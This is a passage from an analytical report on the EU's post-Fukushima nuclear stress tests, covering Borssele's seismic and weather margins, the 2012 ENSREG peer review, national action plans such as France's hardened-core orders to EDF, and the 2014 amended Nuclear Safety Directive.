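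In EPZ's simplified assessment, the weakest component considered could withstand 0.15 g, about twice the acceleration assumed at the foundations. For the containment, EPZ used a general screening value of 0.3 g. It had not carried out a full seismic margin assessment, which examines how much acceleration each component can withstand, or a seismic probabilistic analysis, which also accounts for how often earthquakes of each size occur. The regulator supported EPZ's plan to do at least one of these analyses.

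Borssele was not unusual in this. According to ENSREG, nearly half the countries used neither method for the stress test and claimed general margins instead. Such a claim may well be true, since engineers often build in more strength than needed, but the regulator cannot tell from it which component would fail first, or therefore which improvement would help most. The reviewers also found that countries did not consistently examine fires and floods caused by an earthquake.

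The European Commission named Germany, Lithuania and the Netherlands as the countries with sites designed for less than the IAEA's recommended minimum ground acceleration of 0.1 g. At Borssele in the Netherlands, EPZ estimated that the design earthquake would occur about once in 30,000 years, so the plant easily met the frequency benchmark but still fell below the minimum acceleration. A fixed minimum is useful in such places because a short earthquake record can lead operators to underestimate the hazard. The plant's estimated strength was 0.15 g, so the weakness was probably more in the design basis than in the plant itself. EPZ was to use 0.1 g in its new analysis in 2012.

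### Extreme weather

Among the natural hazards, the weather results were the weakest. Some countries relied on recent records, and ENSREG's reviewers found little evidence that operators had calculated margins. Methods for assessing weather were less developed than those for earthquakes, and the IAEA's new guidance appeared too late to help.

Borssele's original designers assumed that the estuary's daily average temperature would not exceed 21.6 °C, but in July 2006 it peaked at 23.2 °C at nearby Vlissingen. Later analyses showed that cooling was sufficient up to a daily average of 25 °C, at which point the operator, EPZ, must shut the reactor down. EPZ could not quantify the safety margin for lightning. It found that the turbine building had the least spare strength against snow, but that the reactor could still be cooled in other ways if that building's roof collapsed.

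### Severe accidents and the "hardened core"

Operators were better prepared to prevent a severe accident than to limit one. Most guidelines for a melting core assumed a reactor at full power. Few covered a shutdown reactor, a spent fuel pool or simultaneous accidents at several units, although Fukushima Daiichi had involved all three. No country analysed molten fuel in a spent fuel pool. Some plants had hydrogen removal devices sized only for a design-basis accident, while others relied on igniters that might have no power in a blackout. ENSREG criticised some timetables for delaying fixes for weaknesses that operators already knew about.

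The reviewers also found obstacles that an operator could easily miss when checking each piece of equipment separately. Some valves close automatically when they lose power, which normally makes the plant safer but can shut off the pipe needed for emergency cooling. Electric turnstiles might keep workers from reaching equipment they had to operate by hand. Some plants kept mobile pumps or fire engines in buildings that an earthquake could destroy. The European Commission mentioned fire stations in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and the protection of mobile generators at Kozloduy in Bulgaria.

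At Borssele, EPZ identified a cliff edge in its staffing. If an earthquake destroyed the main control room and made the site inaccessible, the plant could run out of shift staff after ten hours. The core could melt at high pressure once the backup water tanks were empty. The system for venting the containment through filters was not qualified for the design-basis earthquake. EPZ proposed improvements to address both problems, including a protected emergency centre.

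More than a third of European plants had adopted a "hardened core", a small set of protected equipment and organisational measures intended to work in conditions much worse than the design basis. It typically includes independent power, pumps, water and instruments. This lets the operator concentrate on a few essential functions instead of strengthening the whole plant.

That figure overstates what was in place, because ENSREG's reviewers elsewhere described plants that had only committed to installing a hardened core. Some countries had not yet decided how severe an event it must withstand. The European Commission listed Belgium, Germany, Switzerland and Finland's Loviisa plant as already using such systems, Slovenia as planning them to some extent, and France as requiring them. It did not list the Netherlands, although Borssele's bunkered power supplies, pumps and emergency control room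 serve much the same purpose. Many reviewers thought the concept needed more study before it could become a European standard.

### Why compliant plants needed improvements

ENSREG's reviewers found no indication that any plant breached its licensing basis, the rules and assumptions on which the regulator had licensed it. They also recorded improvements in every country. Both findings can hold because the licence requires protection up to the design basis, while the stress tests examined what would happen beyond it. At Borssele, for example, a flood of more than 5 m would make the mobile generator unusable, but the plant's design for higher floods does not rely on it.

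A plant can also comply with a design basis that is too low. Tihange met its licence even though it was protected only against floods up to the one-in-400-year level. Even when an operator follows the agreed rules, the regulator still has to decide whether those rules are strict enough.

The compliance finding was also less thorough than it sounds. It relied mainly on the national regulators' own checks, and ENSREG admitted that its reviewers could obtain only a "snapshot" during their visits. For power and cooling, national reports did not have to state conformity explicitly. Inspectors had found minor deviations at some plants and dealt with them through their ordinary procedures. At Borssele, the regulator based its conclusion on decades of supervision, which provided good but mostly existing evidence.

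Dutch press coverage showed how easily readers could confuse the two questions. In May 2012, DutchNews' *The Netherlands' only nuclear power station meets EU standards* (2012) reported a minister's statement that Borssele met those standards by a wide margin. In October, DutchNews' *Holland's only nuclear power plant fails Brussels' safety stress tests* (2012) cited a leaked Commission report on floods, earthquakes and the storage of emergency equipment. The test had no pass mark, so the plant could not fail it. But the plant did fall short of the IAEA's minimum for earthquakes, so the minister's statement was also incomplete. ANVS's *Stress tests nuclear installations*, a later summary by the Dutch regulator, is more accurate. It reports that the plant met all safety requirements with margins and that the test still identified possible improvements.

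### Different readings of the specification

Countries followed the specification fairly closely on power and cooling, but they sometimes interpreted its terms differently. Most took a station blackout to mean the loss of all alternating-current power, while some meant only the loss of the supplies that protect against design-basis accidents. EPZ avoided the ambiguity by reporting two cases for Borssele, one in which the plant lost grid 1 but kept grid 2 and one in which it had only batteries. Comparing the first case with another country's complete blackout would greatly overstate Borssele's advantage.

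Similarly, countries differed on what "alternate heat sink" meant. Most meant another source of water, such as a well or a pond, but some included the release of steam into the air. In EPZ's scenario for the loss of both heat sinks, the reactor could still release steam, and fire engines could still pump water from the estuary. Borssele's figure of more than 14 days therefore cannot be compared with one from a country that counted steam release among the losses.

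Operators also differed in how cautiously they calculated. Batteries were typically designed to last one to three hours, but tests at some plants showed that they would last six to nine. Two plants with identical batteries could therefore report very different times because one used more cautious assumptions. Countries with many reactors often reported results by reactor type, which could hide a weakness at a particular site.

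ENSREG judged these variations acceptable for a new exercise on a short timetable, and discussions with national experts cleared up many of them. But discussion could not replace natural-hazard calculations that operators had never made. The figures in hours and metres are therefore more reliable for finding weak points within a plant than for ranking plants in different countries.

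## How regulators reviewed each other's reports

The peer review took place between January and April 2012, as the third step of the stress test. Experts from 24 countries and the European Commission read the 17 national reports, questioned the regulators who wrote them and visited one plant in each country. They had to check whether each country had followed the specification, look for important problems it had overlooked, and identify strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements. WENRA had drafted the procedure in June 2011, when operators were just starting their assessments, according to the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration's *Peer review and implementation process of EU stress tests post Fukushima Daiichi*.

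### The stages of the review

| Stage | Dates | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 7–8 December 2011 | The UK, Germany and Finland, each with a draft on one topic | Changes to the procedure |
| Desk review | 1–20 January 2012 | At least three experts for each report | Over 2,000 written questions; first drafts of the country reports |
| Topical review in Luxembourg | 5–17 February | Three teams of about 23 reviewers; experts from all 17 regulators | Three topical reports; 17 draft country reports with lists of open questions |
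| Country visits | 11–31 March | Six teams of eight | Final country reports |
| European conclusions | April | The Board | Main report |

The organisers held the pilot about three weeks before the final national reports were due. The UK, Germany and Finland each volunteered a draft on one topic. Together the drafts made up a complete sample report, which the organisers used to rehearse every later stage. According to ENSREG, they found several things to change and concluded that the timetable was very ambitious but achievable.

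In the desk review, each expert read some or all of the national reports and sent written questions to the country concerned, so its regulator could prepare answers before travelling to Luxembourg. The experts also sent their questions to a secretariat at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which grouped them and passed them to everyone reviewing the same topic.

One team reviewed natural hazards, one the loss of power and cooling, and one severe accidents. Each regulator presented its report to all three teams, answered the written questions and then took new ones. The teams heard three countries a day. Afterwards they discussed their findings until they reached a consensus, compared results with each other and reorganized them by country.

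A reviewer who hears 17 countries on the same topic within days can easily spot what one of them lacks. For example, the European Commission lists plants that had no instruments to record earthquakes on the site: Borssele, Dukovany in the Czech Republic, Oskarshamn in Sweden, six German plants and every plant in Ukraine. A regulator that looked only at its own country might have thought it normal to have none. All these plants had plans to install them.

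The regulators received the draft country reports before the visits and began discussing them with the reviewers by e-mail and telephone. Each visit lasted three or four days. The review team worked through the questions left open in Luxembourg and went to a plant it chose. The regulator had to provide staff, facilities and all necessary information, though reviewers might need security clearance for some of it.

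These plant visits were useful for checking particular statements in a national report, such as where an operator stored its mobile pumps, but they were not inspections. The European Commission stressed that they should not encroach on the national authorities' responsibility for inspecting plants. The sites visited in March had 43 reactors, about 30% of those in operation, but a team of eight with a few days for the whole country could hardly have examined several reactors in detail.

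### Who could review whom

Each EU member state, Switzerland, Ukraine and the Commission could nominate one expert per topic and decide what qualifications that expert needed. Most nominees were experienced regulators, but some were scientists or consultants.

In Luxembourg, experts took no part when their team reviewed their own country's report, and no visiting team included anyone from the country it visited. ENSREG mentions no similar rule on past employment or consultancy work. Such a rule would have been useful for the consultants, who may have worked for operators or authorities in several countries.

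Countries could state whose reports they wanted to review, and the secretariat took this into account when it chose the visiting teams. A government worried about a plant across its border could therefore try to get one of its experts onto the team reviewing that country. The country under review also had to confirm the team's composition, a condition that also appears in the specification FANC issued in May 2011. This power to approve the team probably made regulators more willing to open their files, but it also gave them a chance to keep out a reviewer they expected to be difficult. ENSREG mentions no case in which a regulator did so.

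FANC's text had called for teams of seven, with the same two people on every team to keep the standard consistent. The timetable made this impossible because one team visiting one country a week would have needed 17 weeks. ENSREG instead sent out six teams in parallel. Each had a leader, a rapporteur who drafted the report, and two reviewers for each topic. The reviewers had all attended the Luxembourg meetings. The Commission supplied the rapporteur and one other member of each team.

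An eight-member Board supervised the review and wrote the main report. Philippe Jamet of France chaired it, with a deputy from Spain and a project manager from the Czech Republic. The leaders of the three topical teams came from the United Kingdom, Sweden and Slovakia. Andreas Molin of Austria represented the EU states without nuclear plants, and the Commission had one seat. Six of the eight members therefore came from countries whose reports were under review.

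Seven countries that had no report under review also sent experts: Austria, Denmark, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland. With no report of their own at stake, these experts could criticise a regulator without wondering how its staff would respond in their own reviews. They probably knew less about running reactors, but this mattered less because the review relied so heavily on asking for evidence.

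The national regulator could comment on the draft report about its country, but the review team decided the final text. Otherwise, a regulator could have delayed or softened any criticism by refusing to agree to it. The team's authority covered only the report, and each regulator still decided what the operators in its country had to do.

All the national reports appeared in English, so reviewers, journalists and critics could read any of them without waiting for a translation. Most also appeared in the national language. ENSREG recommended that operators publish their own reports unless security or other protected interests prevented it. Many did, and by October 2012 all the operators' reports were on ENSREG's website.

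### How much work the reviewers had

ENSREG counted "over 70" reviewers in the text of its report but named 80 in the annex. *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), the joint statement that ENSREG and the European Commission issued with the report, also gives 80. The difference is most likely because some experts replaced others between stages. Three teams of about 23 make roughly 70 people, and the annex names four reviewers from Finland and five from Romania, although each country was entitled to only three. The Commission's figure of around 90 experts at the Luxembourg meetings may include observers from outside the EU and from the IAEA.

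The reviewers and observers asked 2,014 written questions. Fourteen were for all countries, and the other 2,000 averaged about 118 per country, from 62 for Lithuania to 175 for Spain. Reviewers wrote an average of 25 to 29 questions each, depending on which count of reviewers is right, but Ukraine's three reviewers sent 175 in total and Sweden's three sent seven.

In Luxembourg, the team reviewing severe accidents had 931 written questions to cover, about 55 per country. It saw three countries a day, so it faced around 165 questions daily. In an eight-hour day, that would leave less than three minutes for each, even without the presentations. Grouping similar questions reduced the number, but many answers must still have been short.

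Natural hazards, where the reports were weakest, drew only 422 questions, probably because there were fewer calculations to ask about.

The reviewers also divided their effort by country rather than by reactor. The Netherlands received 90 questions about its report on Borssele, its only power reactor, while France, with by far the most reactors in Europe, received 144. The reviewers visited one plant in each country in March. They were therefore much more likely to miss a weakness at a particular French plant than one at Borssele. ENSREG acknowledged that national reports from countries with many plants often gave only summaries and left the details to the operators' reports.

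### Public comments and the independence objection

Critics had questioned the regulators' independence before the stress test began. At a meeting with Commissioner Oettinger in spring 2011, Greenpeace argued that having operators carry out assessments and send them to the national regulator was no good guarantee of independence. The trade union federation EPSU reported that other speakers warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator becomes too close to an industry to remain critical of it. After the Commission's interim report, Greenpeace's Jan Haverkamp complained that some national regulators lacked independence from both operators and public authorities, according to Eurasia Review's *Weak Public Debate On Nuclear Stress Tests Fails To Reassure EU Citizens*.

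Participants raised the same objection to the peer review at a public meeting in Brussels on 17 January 2012. ENSREG's *Public Meeting 17 January, 2012* (2012) lists officials, an industry association, a trade union confederation and Haverkamp among the speakers. The chairman noted in his conclusions that participants had questioned the review's independence.

The objection applies most strongly to how ENSREG chose the reviewers. Regulators nominated most of them, and many reviewers knew that colleagues from the countries they were assessing would assess their own country in turn. No environmental group was represented on the teams. However, about a third of the named reviewers came from the Commission or from countries with no report under review, and they asked over a third of the questions.

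| Reviewers nominated by | Named reviewers | Written questions | Questions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 countries under review | 53 | 1,277 | 24 |
| Seven countries with no report under review | 13 | 322 | 25 |
| European Commission | 14 | 399 | 29 |

(Croatia, an observer, asked the remaining 16. ENSREG's text mentions 13 Commission experts, one fewer than its list.)

The regulators' experts asked almost as many questions as the other experts, which suggests that regulators were not going easy on one another. This is only weak evidence, because a reviewer can ask many harmless questions, but the conclusions also support it. The reviewers' sharpest criticism, about margins for natural hazards, applied to most of the countries that had nominated them.

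The review offered less protection against mistakes that all regulators shared. Reviewers who had accepted the same assumptions at home were unlikely to question them abroad. All reviewers also depended on information from the regulator under review. ENSREG acknowledged that the review could not replace the more detailed work of national regulators. That limit was reasonable for a four-month exercise, but it meant the review could not determine whether a regulator had been too lenient with its operators for years.

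Two leading figures in the process later accepted part of the criticism. At a second public meeting, on 8 May, Oettinger said that nuclear regulators should be as free from influence as central banks and promised a draft law by the end of the year. He declined to name countries whose regulators were less independent, according to Agence Europe's *Oettinger promises draft revised safety rules by end 2012* (2012). Donelli's *Ensreg Forms Task Force To Study Peer Review Proposals* (2012) reported that ENSREG's chairman, Andrej Stritar, also listed stronger independence for national regulators among the improvements to come. Nuclear Engineering International described the peer review as evaluating regulators as much as plants. The review did evaluate regulators' technical judgement, but reviewers had no mandate to examine how governments funded regulators or appointed their heads, which largely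 determines their independence.

The public had little influence on the technical review. Speaking for Greenpeace Switzerland, Kühni (2012) complained in *First Public Meeting on the EU stress test* that the organisers welcomed suggestions on procedure but not on the national reports. People could post comments on a website from 1 to 20 January, and ENSREG forwarded those on particular countries or reactors to the national regulator. A complaint that a regulator had overlooked a defect would therefore go back to that same regulator. The website also closed on the last day of the desk review, too late for most comments to shape the written questions.

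The comments dealt mainly with public involvement, the review process, and two subjects outside the reviewers' mandate: off-site emergency preparedness and security (especially aircraft crashes). ENSREG said that public input had improved the process and influenced the structure of the final report. Participants told the organisers that local events would work better than one large meeting in Brussels. Several countries held such events, and Board members attended some of them.

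Kühni also asked whether the reviewers would hold every plant to WENRA's reference levels as a minimum, and what would happen if they found violations. This mattered because the levels were the only detailed standard that all of WENRA's members had accepted. The reviewers did not systematically check plants against the levels. Instead, they recommended that national regulators consider how best to ensure that plants continued to meet such requirements. There would hardly have been time for a full check, which had taken WENRA's panels 18 months of meetings.

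### Disagreements with national regulators

In the country reports, reviewers were willing to contradict a national regulator on technical questions. France used probabilistic seismic hazard assessment, which estimates how often earthquakes of each strength will occur at a site, for only three plants: Saint-Alban, Flamanville and Civaux. The reviewers recommended that the French regulator introduce it for new reactors and when revising the design earthquake at existing ones. Without it, a regulator cannot state how likely an earthquake stronger than the design earthquake is, so nobody can compare the plant's protection with the one-in-10,000-years benchmark.

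The recommendation did not bind France. The French regulator, ASN, responded to the peer review with a national action plan in December 2012. ASN's *Closure Report of the Stress Tests NACP* (2020) reports on the plan's completion and separately marks the recommendations specific to France. The review immediately put the disagreement on record and obliged ASN to answer it in public.

At Borssele, the disagreement led to a quicker result. The Dutch regulator had found EPZ's information on earthquakes plausible, but the plant's design earthquake was below the IAEA's minimum, and the reviewers recommended that regulators consider that minimum in future periodic safety reviews. In October 2012, the European Commission reported that EPZ's new analysis would use the minimum. The reviewers may not deserve all the credit, because ENSREG noted that the countries below the minimum already had plans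 to correct this.

The reviewers were harder to satisfy about flood protection at Borssele. The Netherlands pointed to its programme for strengthening the dykes, which was to give more protection than the law required, but the reviewers still recommended a thorough check of this approach against new IAEA guidance.

Other regulators received little criticism. Switzerland's regulator, ENSI, had to answer 123 written questions and received two recommendations. ENSI wrote in its *Action Plan Fukushima 2014* (2014) that the review had confirmed its own conclusions about the safety of Swiss plants. This is accurate, but the confirmation is only as strong as the evidence that reviewers could examine in a few weeks.

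### The four recommendations

The Board made four main recommendations for Europe as a whole:

- WENRA should write guidance on assessing natural hazards, and on margins and cliff edges beyond the design basis.
- ENSREG should emphasise the importance of periodic safety reviews, and of reassessing natural hazards at least every ten years.
- National regulators should consider the urgent implementation of known measures to protect the containment, including ways to lower pressure in the reactor, prevent hydrogen explosions and keep the containment from bursting.
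- National regulators should consider measures to prevent accidents caused by extreme natural hazards and limit their consequences, such as bunkered equipment, protected mobile equipment and emergency centres, and rescue teams that can reach a plant quickly.

The Board addressed the first two recommendations to bodies that could act on them directly, and WENRA did write the guidance. The wording for national regulators is weaker. Asking a regulator to "consider" something urgent is almost a contradiction, especially as the Board wrote elsewhere that countries without the equipment to protect the containment should install it. The wording is probably cautious because neither the Board nor ENSREG could give orders to a national regulator.

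ENSREG endorsed the report in late April 2012. Austria abstained, although it had a seat on the Board and its reviewers had asked 147 questions. Modern Power Systems reported that members also disagreed over a proposal to harmonize off-site emergency preparedness across the EU, which several considered complicated. Most members also thought it too early to discuss a review of nuclear safety legislation.

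### Additional plant visits

On the day the report came out, Oettinger announced more plant visits and further analysis of some safety aspects. "Soundness is more important than timing," he said, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* (2012). The regulators were less keen to reopen the results, and on 3 July ENSREG's members, including the Commission, agreed that the peer review was finished. The new visits would be fact-finding trips to prepare for later workshops on how countries were carrying out the improvements, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

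In September 2012, review teams visited eight more reactor sites. According to the European Commission, the visits were meant to show reviewers different types of reactor, allow discussion of progress on improvements, and ease concerns about plants close to other member states. After these visits, reviewers had seen every type of reactor then operating in Europe. This closed a gap left by visiting one plant per country, since some countries had several designs. But because the visits were officially a follow-up, they had little chance of changing the April conclusions.

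As NS Energy pointed out, the Commission's October 2012 communication compared countries' results, whereas ENSREG's country reports each dealt with only one country. ENSREG had avoided such comparisons. Regulators had good technical reasons to distrust them, because the figures rested on inconsistent assumptions, but regulators would also have to explain a poor result at home.

### Why the Board did not want to repeat it

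The Board called the peer review an "exceptional exercise, which cannot be reproduced frequently", because it had demanded so much from the participating countries, but most participants judged it very positively. In a presentation in Japan that December, the Board's chairman estimated that the stress tests and peer review together took about 500 person-years (Jamet (2012), in *The European stress tests, peer review and follow-up actions*). That is about three and a half person-years per reactor.

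Jamet did not break the figure down, but the reviewers can only have accounted for a small part of it. Even if all 80 had worked full time from January to April, they would have contributed about 27 person-years, or 5% of the total. This leaves out the secretariat and the regulators' staff who prepared answers, but most of the remaining effort must have gone into the assessments by operators and national regulators. A peer review can therefore take fairly little effort compared with the work it checks. The greater difficulty was that the review took experienced people away from their own regulators, many of them at the same time and soon after they had finished their national reports.

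The EU's later peer reviews have each covered one topic, the ageing of plants in 2017 and fire protection in 2023 (ENSI, 2026). ENSREG scheduled the final public meeting on fire protection for June 2025 (ENSI's *EU Topical Peer Review on fire protection in nuclear facilities*), so that review took about two years, compared with four months for all three topics in 2012.

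## How findings became changes at the plants

The peer review of April 2012 produced recommendations, which only national regulators could turn into orders to operators. ENSREG then set out to make each regulator state publicly what it would require and by when, and the European Council supported this in June. In an action plan of 25 July, ENSREG asked every regulator to publish a national action plan by the end of the year, according to ASN.

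Each plan had to cover the regulator's conclusions from the stress test, the peer reviewers' recommendations, the lessons that parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety had drawn at an extraordinary meeting in August 2012, and measures from other national reviews. The public could therefore find a country's post-Fukushima work in one document, but could not always tell which exercise had prompted a particular measure.

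### The Commission's cost estimate

In October 2012, while regulators were still writing their plans, the Commission reported that practically all plants needed improvements and that hundreds of upgrades had been identified. It estimated the cost at €30–200 million per reactor, or €10–25 billion for the 132 reactors operating in the EU.

The two ranges do not quite match. Upgrading 132 reactors at €30 million each would cost about €4 billion, well below the lower total of €10 billion. The totals imply an average of €76–189 million per reactor, so the Commission probably expected few upgrades to cost close to €30 million.

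The European Commission based these figures on estimates by the French regulator and said that the national action plans still had to confirm them. France had more than a third of the EU's reactors, but its costs were a poor guide to those in some other countries. In June 2012, France ordered new bunkered equipment for every reactor, while Germany already had comparable systems.

Later spending is hard to attribute to Fukushima. Batinfo's *Report of the Court of Auditors*, a trade-press summary of a French audit, puts the cost of maintaining 56 reactors at more than €6 billion a year, or about €107 million each. It cites both ageing and stricter safety requirements, particularly after Fukushima, as reasons. If an operator replaces a worn pump with one that can withstand a stronger earthquake, there is no obvious way to divide the bill between ageing and safety requirements.

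### Seventeen plans in five days

ENSREG reviewed the plans at a workshop in Brussels from 22 to 26 April 2013. Experts from other countries had read them beforehand, and the public could send questions for four weeks in February and March. Each of the 17 regulators presented its plan to the full meeting. Twelve rapporteurs worked in pairs. Each pair covered up to three plans, and no rapporteur covered their own country.

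The workshop was a much lighter check than the 2012 peer review. ENSREG stated that the workshop was not meant to assess individual measures technically. Reviewers could point out a missing recommendation or a late date, but they did not calculate whether a planned pump would deliver enough water. They wanted France to give higher priority to better filters for the vents that relieve containment pressure, and they noted that Germany had set no schedule for some of its further work.

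The countries' timetables differed considerably:

| Country | Planned completion, as of April 2013 |
|---|---|
| Germany | Some remaining work in 2013, the rest in 2014–2015; some items undated |
| Belgium | Most actions by the end of 2013, three in 2017; a few undated |
| Finland | Most actions by the end of 2014, resulting modifications by 2018 |
| Bulgaria | End of 2017 |
| Czech Republic | End of 2017 |
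| Hungary | End of 2018 |
| France | 2018, with some tasks left to later periodic safety reviews |

Operators bought much of their mobile equipment, such as pumps and diesel generators, very soon after the accident. Larger modifications first needed studies, detailed designs and often the regulator's approval, and manufacturers had limited capacity. Most countries expected to install these modifications between 2015 and 2018, and the latest planned date was 2020.

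### Which deadlines held

Regulators updated their plans at the end of 2014 and discussed them at a second workshop in April 2015. Since then, countries have usually reported on progress every two years. The latest joint status report listed on ENSREG's *Nuclear safety stress tests* page dates from 2023.

Bulgaria and the Czech Republic had both planned to finish by the end of 2017. ENSREG lists updated plans from December 2018, March 2020 and December 2021 for Bulgaria, and from January 2018, December 2019 and February 2022 for the Czech Republic. Regulators can update a plan until operators have carried out all the recommendations, so both countries probably overran by about four years or more.

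One important measure, equipment to cool molten fuel, was late. At the 2013 workshop, Bulgaria was waiting for international studies before choosing a method, and the reviewers called the Czech work on the problem crucial. WENRA's 2023 survey still described both countries as installing the equipment. The survey also found that Hungary had not completed an independent water source for cooling the containment, five years after the end date in its plan.

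A count of finished actions does not clearly show a country's progress. Bulgaria, for example, combined several jobs under one action, and a new procedure can count as much as years of work on a containment. The unfinished measures in WENRA's survey were some of the hardest to engineer, so a country could have completed nearly all its actions and still lack an important safeguard.

Greenpeace criticised the slow pace, and found that several countries had failed to introduce crucial protection against earthquakes, floods and hydrogen explosions. According to NS Energy, an earlier Greenpeace report, from April 2013, examined 13 of 145 European plants without making clear why it chose them. Readers therefore cannot tell from that report how common the problems were. But it did identify a real dilemma between acting quickly and evaluating thoroughly. Some operators, as at Wylfa in the United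 Kingdom, acted quickly without any guarantee that the measures would be sufficient, while others, as at Cattenom in France, planned thorough evaluations that would take more than a decade.

### The French orders of June 2012

On 26 June 2012, without waiting for the national action plan, ASN issued binding orders to EDF, the company that runs France's nuclear power plants. Most of the orders had deadlines. The most important one required every plant to have a hardened core of safety measures to prevent fuel from melting or limit the damage, limit large radioactive releases, and allow EDF to manage the emergency.

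EDF had to propose this core by 30 June, four days after the order, which it could do only if it had already done much of the work. The new equipment had to be independent of existing systems and different from them in design, unless EDF could justify an exception.

The regulator reported the results in ASN's *Follow-up to the French Nuclear Power Plant Stress Tests* (2020), the closure report on its action plan:

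| What EDF had to do | Deadline | Result by December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the watertight perimeter around safety equipment | June 2012 | Done on time |
| Install a temporary generator at each reactor | June 2013 | Done on time |
| Finish flood protection at seven sites, begun after the 1999 flood at Le Blayais | December 2014 | Done |
| Extend battery life | December 2014 | Increased from one hour to two |
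| Protect sites against floods beyond the design basis | December 2017 | Done at all sites concerned |
| Install additional detectors for hydrogen and for molten fuel leaving the vessel | December 2017 | Installed at all 19 sites |
| Install a permanent, protected generator at each reactor | December 2018 | In service at 54 of 56 reactors |

The permanent generators were the largest job. For each reactor, EDF had to put up a bunkered building with a diesel generator, its cooling system and its fuel tanks. Reviewers at the 2013 workshop called the French timetable ambitious, and EDF missed a deadline at the end of 2018. ASN attributed the delay to construction difficulties, problems during testing and the Covid-19 pandemic, though the pandemic began after that deadline.

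The temporary generators were less robust, but they arrived five and a half years before the deadline for the permanent ones. They had to power at least the essential instruments and controls and the control room lighting. Even that minimum would be valuable, because operators at Fukushima Daiichi had lost their instrument readings within minutes of the flood. At the 900 MWe reactors, the smallest French series, the generators also powered a mobile pump for injecting water into the reactor when its cooling circuit was open. ASN made a similar choice when it preferred modifications that improved safety at once and left detailed calculations of margins until later.

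EDF also created a rapid intervention force, known by its French initials FARN, with four regional centres. ASN required the force to start work at a damaged site within 12 hours of mobilisation and to deploy its equipment in less than 24. By the end of 2020 it could assist up to six reactors at once and had held 45 exercises at nuclear sites. Helping to restore electricity on the island of Saint-Martin after Hurricane Irma tested its logistics under real conditions, but not its work at a reactor.

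The FARN was already operating, but it would reach a plant long after the two-hour batteries had run down. Until it arrived, a plant that had lost all its other power supplies would depend on its own protected generator, so the delay to the generators still mattered.

### What ASN counted as "completed"

ASN's closure report marks its items "completed", but some orders required only a study or a proposal, so EDF could fulfil them without building anything.

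ASN asked whether EDF could build an underground barrier to keep contaminated water out of the groundwater after a meltdown. EDF replied that it could not do so at every site at an acceptable cost. ASN asked for further studies of other measures and marked the item completed. It also marked as completed the item on the embankments that protect Fessenheim and Tricastin from flooding, although part of the Tricastin embankment still needed strengthening against an extreme earthquake. EDF planned to finish that work by the end of 2022 and had taken compensatory measures in the meantime.

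The emergency centres were also unfinished. EDF had strengthened existing ones against the design-basis earthquake and a higher flood. Only Flamanville had a new centre built to withstand extreme hazards, and the other sites were to receive an improved version of it.

Closing the plan was defensible as an administrative step, since EDF had answered each order and ASN continued to supervise the remaining work. But closing it makes the report a poor record of what had been installed at the plants, and the public could easily have understood "completed" to mean that the equipment was in place.

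### Finishing the hardened core after 2020

ASNR, the authority that replaced ASN in 2025, says that EDF is completing the hardened core's deployment as part of its fourth periodic safety reviews, which take place around 40 years after a reactor starts up. According to EDF's *Rapport annuel sur la mise en œuvre des prescriptions du 4e réexamen* (2026), the company first spends five to six years on studies common to a whole series of reactors, and then examines each reactor individually.

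ASN set the conditions for France's 900 MWe reactors in 2021, and ASNR set those for the larger 1,300 MWe reactors on 1 July 2025. A review of the 1,450 MWe reactors is in progress (ASNR, 2026). Under ASNR's provisional schedule, the long shutdowns for the 1,300 MWe reactors run from 2026, starting with Paluel 1, to 2034, when Golfech 2 and Penly 2 are due. Some French reactors may therefore receive the last parts of the core 23 years after the Fukushima accident. Greenpeace was right to expect a long wait at Cattenom, where the shutdowns are due between 2027 and 2033.

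Combining the work with periodic reviews lets EDF use shutdowns it needs anyway, design equipment once for a whole series of reactors and correct mistakes found at the first ones. The 2013 workshop had also warned that ambitious post-Fukushima programmes should not distract operators from everyday safety. But combining the work this way also means that reactors run for years with incomplete protection against the most extreme events. *LTE French 1300 MWe reactor fleet* (2025), an expert report by Austria's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) on extending these reactors' operation, still devoted one of its general recommendations to the post-Fukushima action plan.

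### Germany's shorter programme

Germany planned to finish most of its measures with deadlines by 2015 because it had less left to do. After Chernobyl, its operators had installed filtered vents, devices to control hydrogen and procedures for cooling a reactor when normal systems failed. They added mobile diesel generators in 2011 and 2012. Germany had also decided in 2011 to abandon nuclear power, so a programme as long as the French one would have been pointless.

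Reviewers at the workshop found the measures in the German plan clear, but asked for better plans to report when the work was complete. France published a closure report in which outsiders could find delays and unfinished work, including some listed under "completed".

Belgium's regulator issued no binding orders, yet the workshop found that the country's actions were mainly on schedule. France missed a major deadline that was legally binding. Belgium had far fewer reactors and was still in the early stages of the work in 2013, so the comparison does not show that orders are unnecessary. The size of the engineering job seems to have affected the timetable more than whether the deadlines were legally binding.

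Finland preferred to add independent, protected fixed systems rather than rely heavily on mobile generators and pumps. At Loviisa, for example, the operator planned air-cooled units, powered by an air-cooled diesel generator, to remove heat if the plant lost its seawater supply. Fixed systems do not need to be transported and connected during a disaster, but they take longer to install.

### What EU law made binding in 2014

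The EU strengthened its law alongside the upgrades, which a Commission report carried by EU Monitor calls a "two-track approach". The Commission had found that the 2009 Nuclear Safety Directive had no procedure for agreeing technical standards or conducting joint safety reviews, set only minimal rules on regulators' independence, and required peer review only of each country's legal and institutional framework.

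The amended directive of July 2014 obliges member states to ensure the following:

- Operators must aim to prevent accidents and, if one occurs, avoid large radioactive releases and releases too early for emergency services to respond. This objective applies fully to new plants. At existing ones, it guides reasonably practicable improvements.
- Operators must reassess each plant at least every ten years.
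- Regulators must have enough money and staff, and must be separate from bodies that promote nuclear power.
- Countries must examine a common safety topic at least every six years, starting in 2017, invite other member states to review the results, and publish them.
- A country that suffers an accident requiring off-site emergency measures must promptly invite an international peer review.

The directive still leaves each country to decide how to follow up a review. It did not turn WENRA's reference levels into EU law or let the Commission order changes at a plant. The duty to invite reviewers after an accident does not automatically trigger a stress test of every reactor in Europe, so after another accident outside the EU, governments would again have to agree to hold one.

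The topical reviews, held every six years, made part of the 2011–12 stress test procedure permanent. Countries joined the stress test voluntarily, but member states are now legally required to take part in the reviews. Each review covers a much narrower subject than the stress test did.

### The reviews on ageing and fire

WENRA again supplied the technical method for the first topical review, on ageing. Its *Publications* page lists the specification, dated December 2016. Regulators wrote national assessments, and experts from other countries questioned them. The review covered operators' general programmes for managing ageing, as well as electrical cables, concealed pipes, reactor pressure vessels and concrete containment structures.

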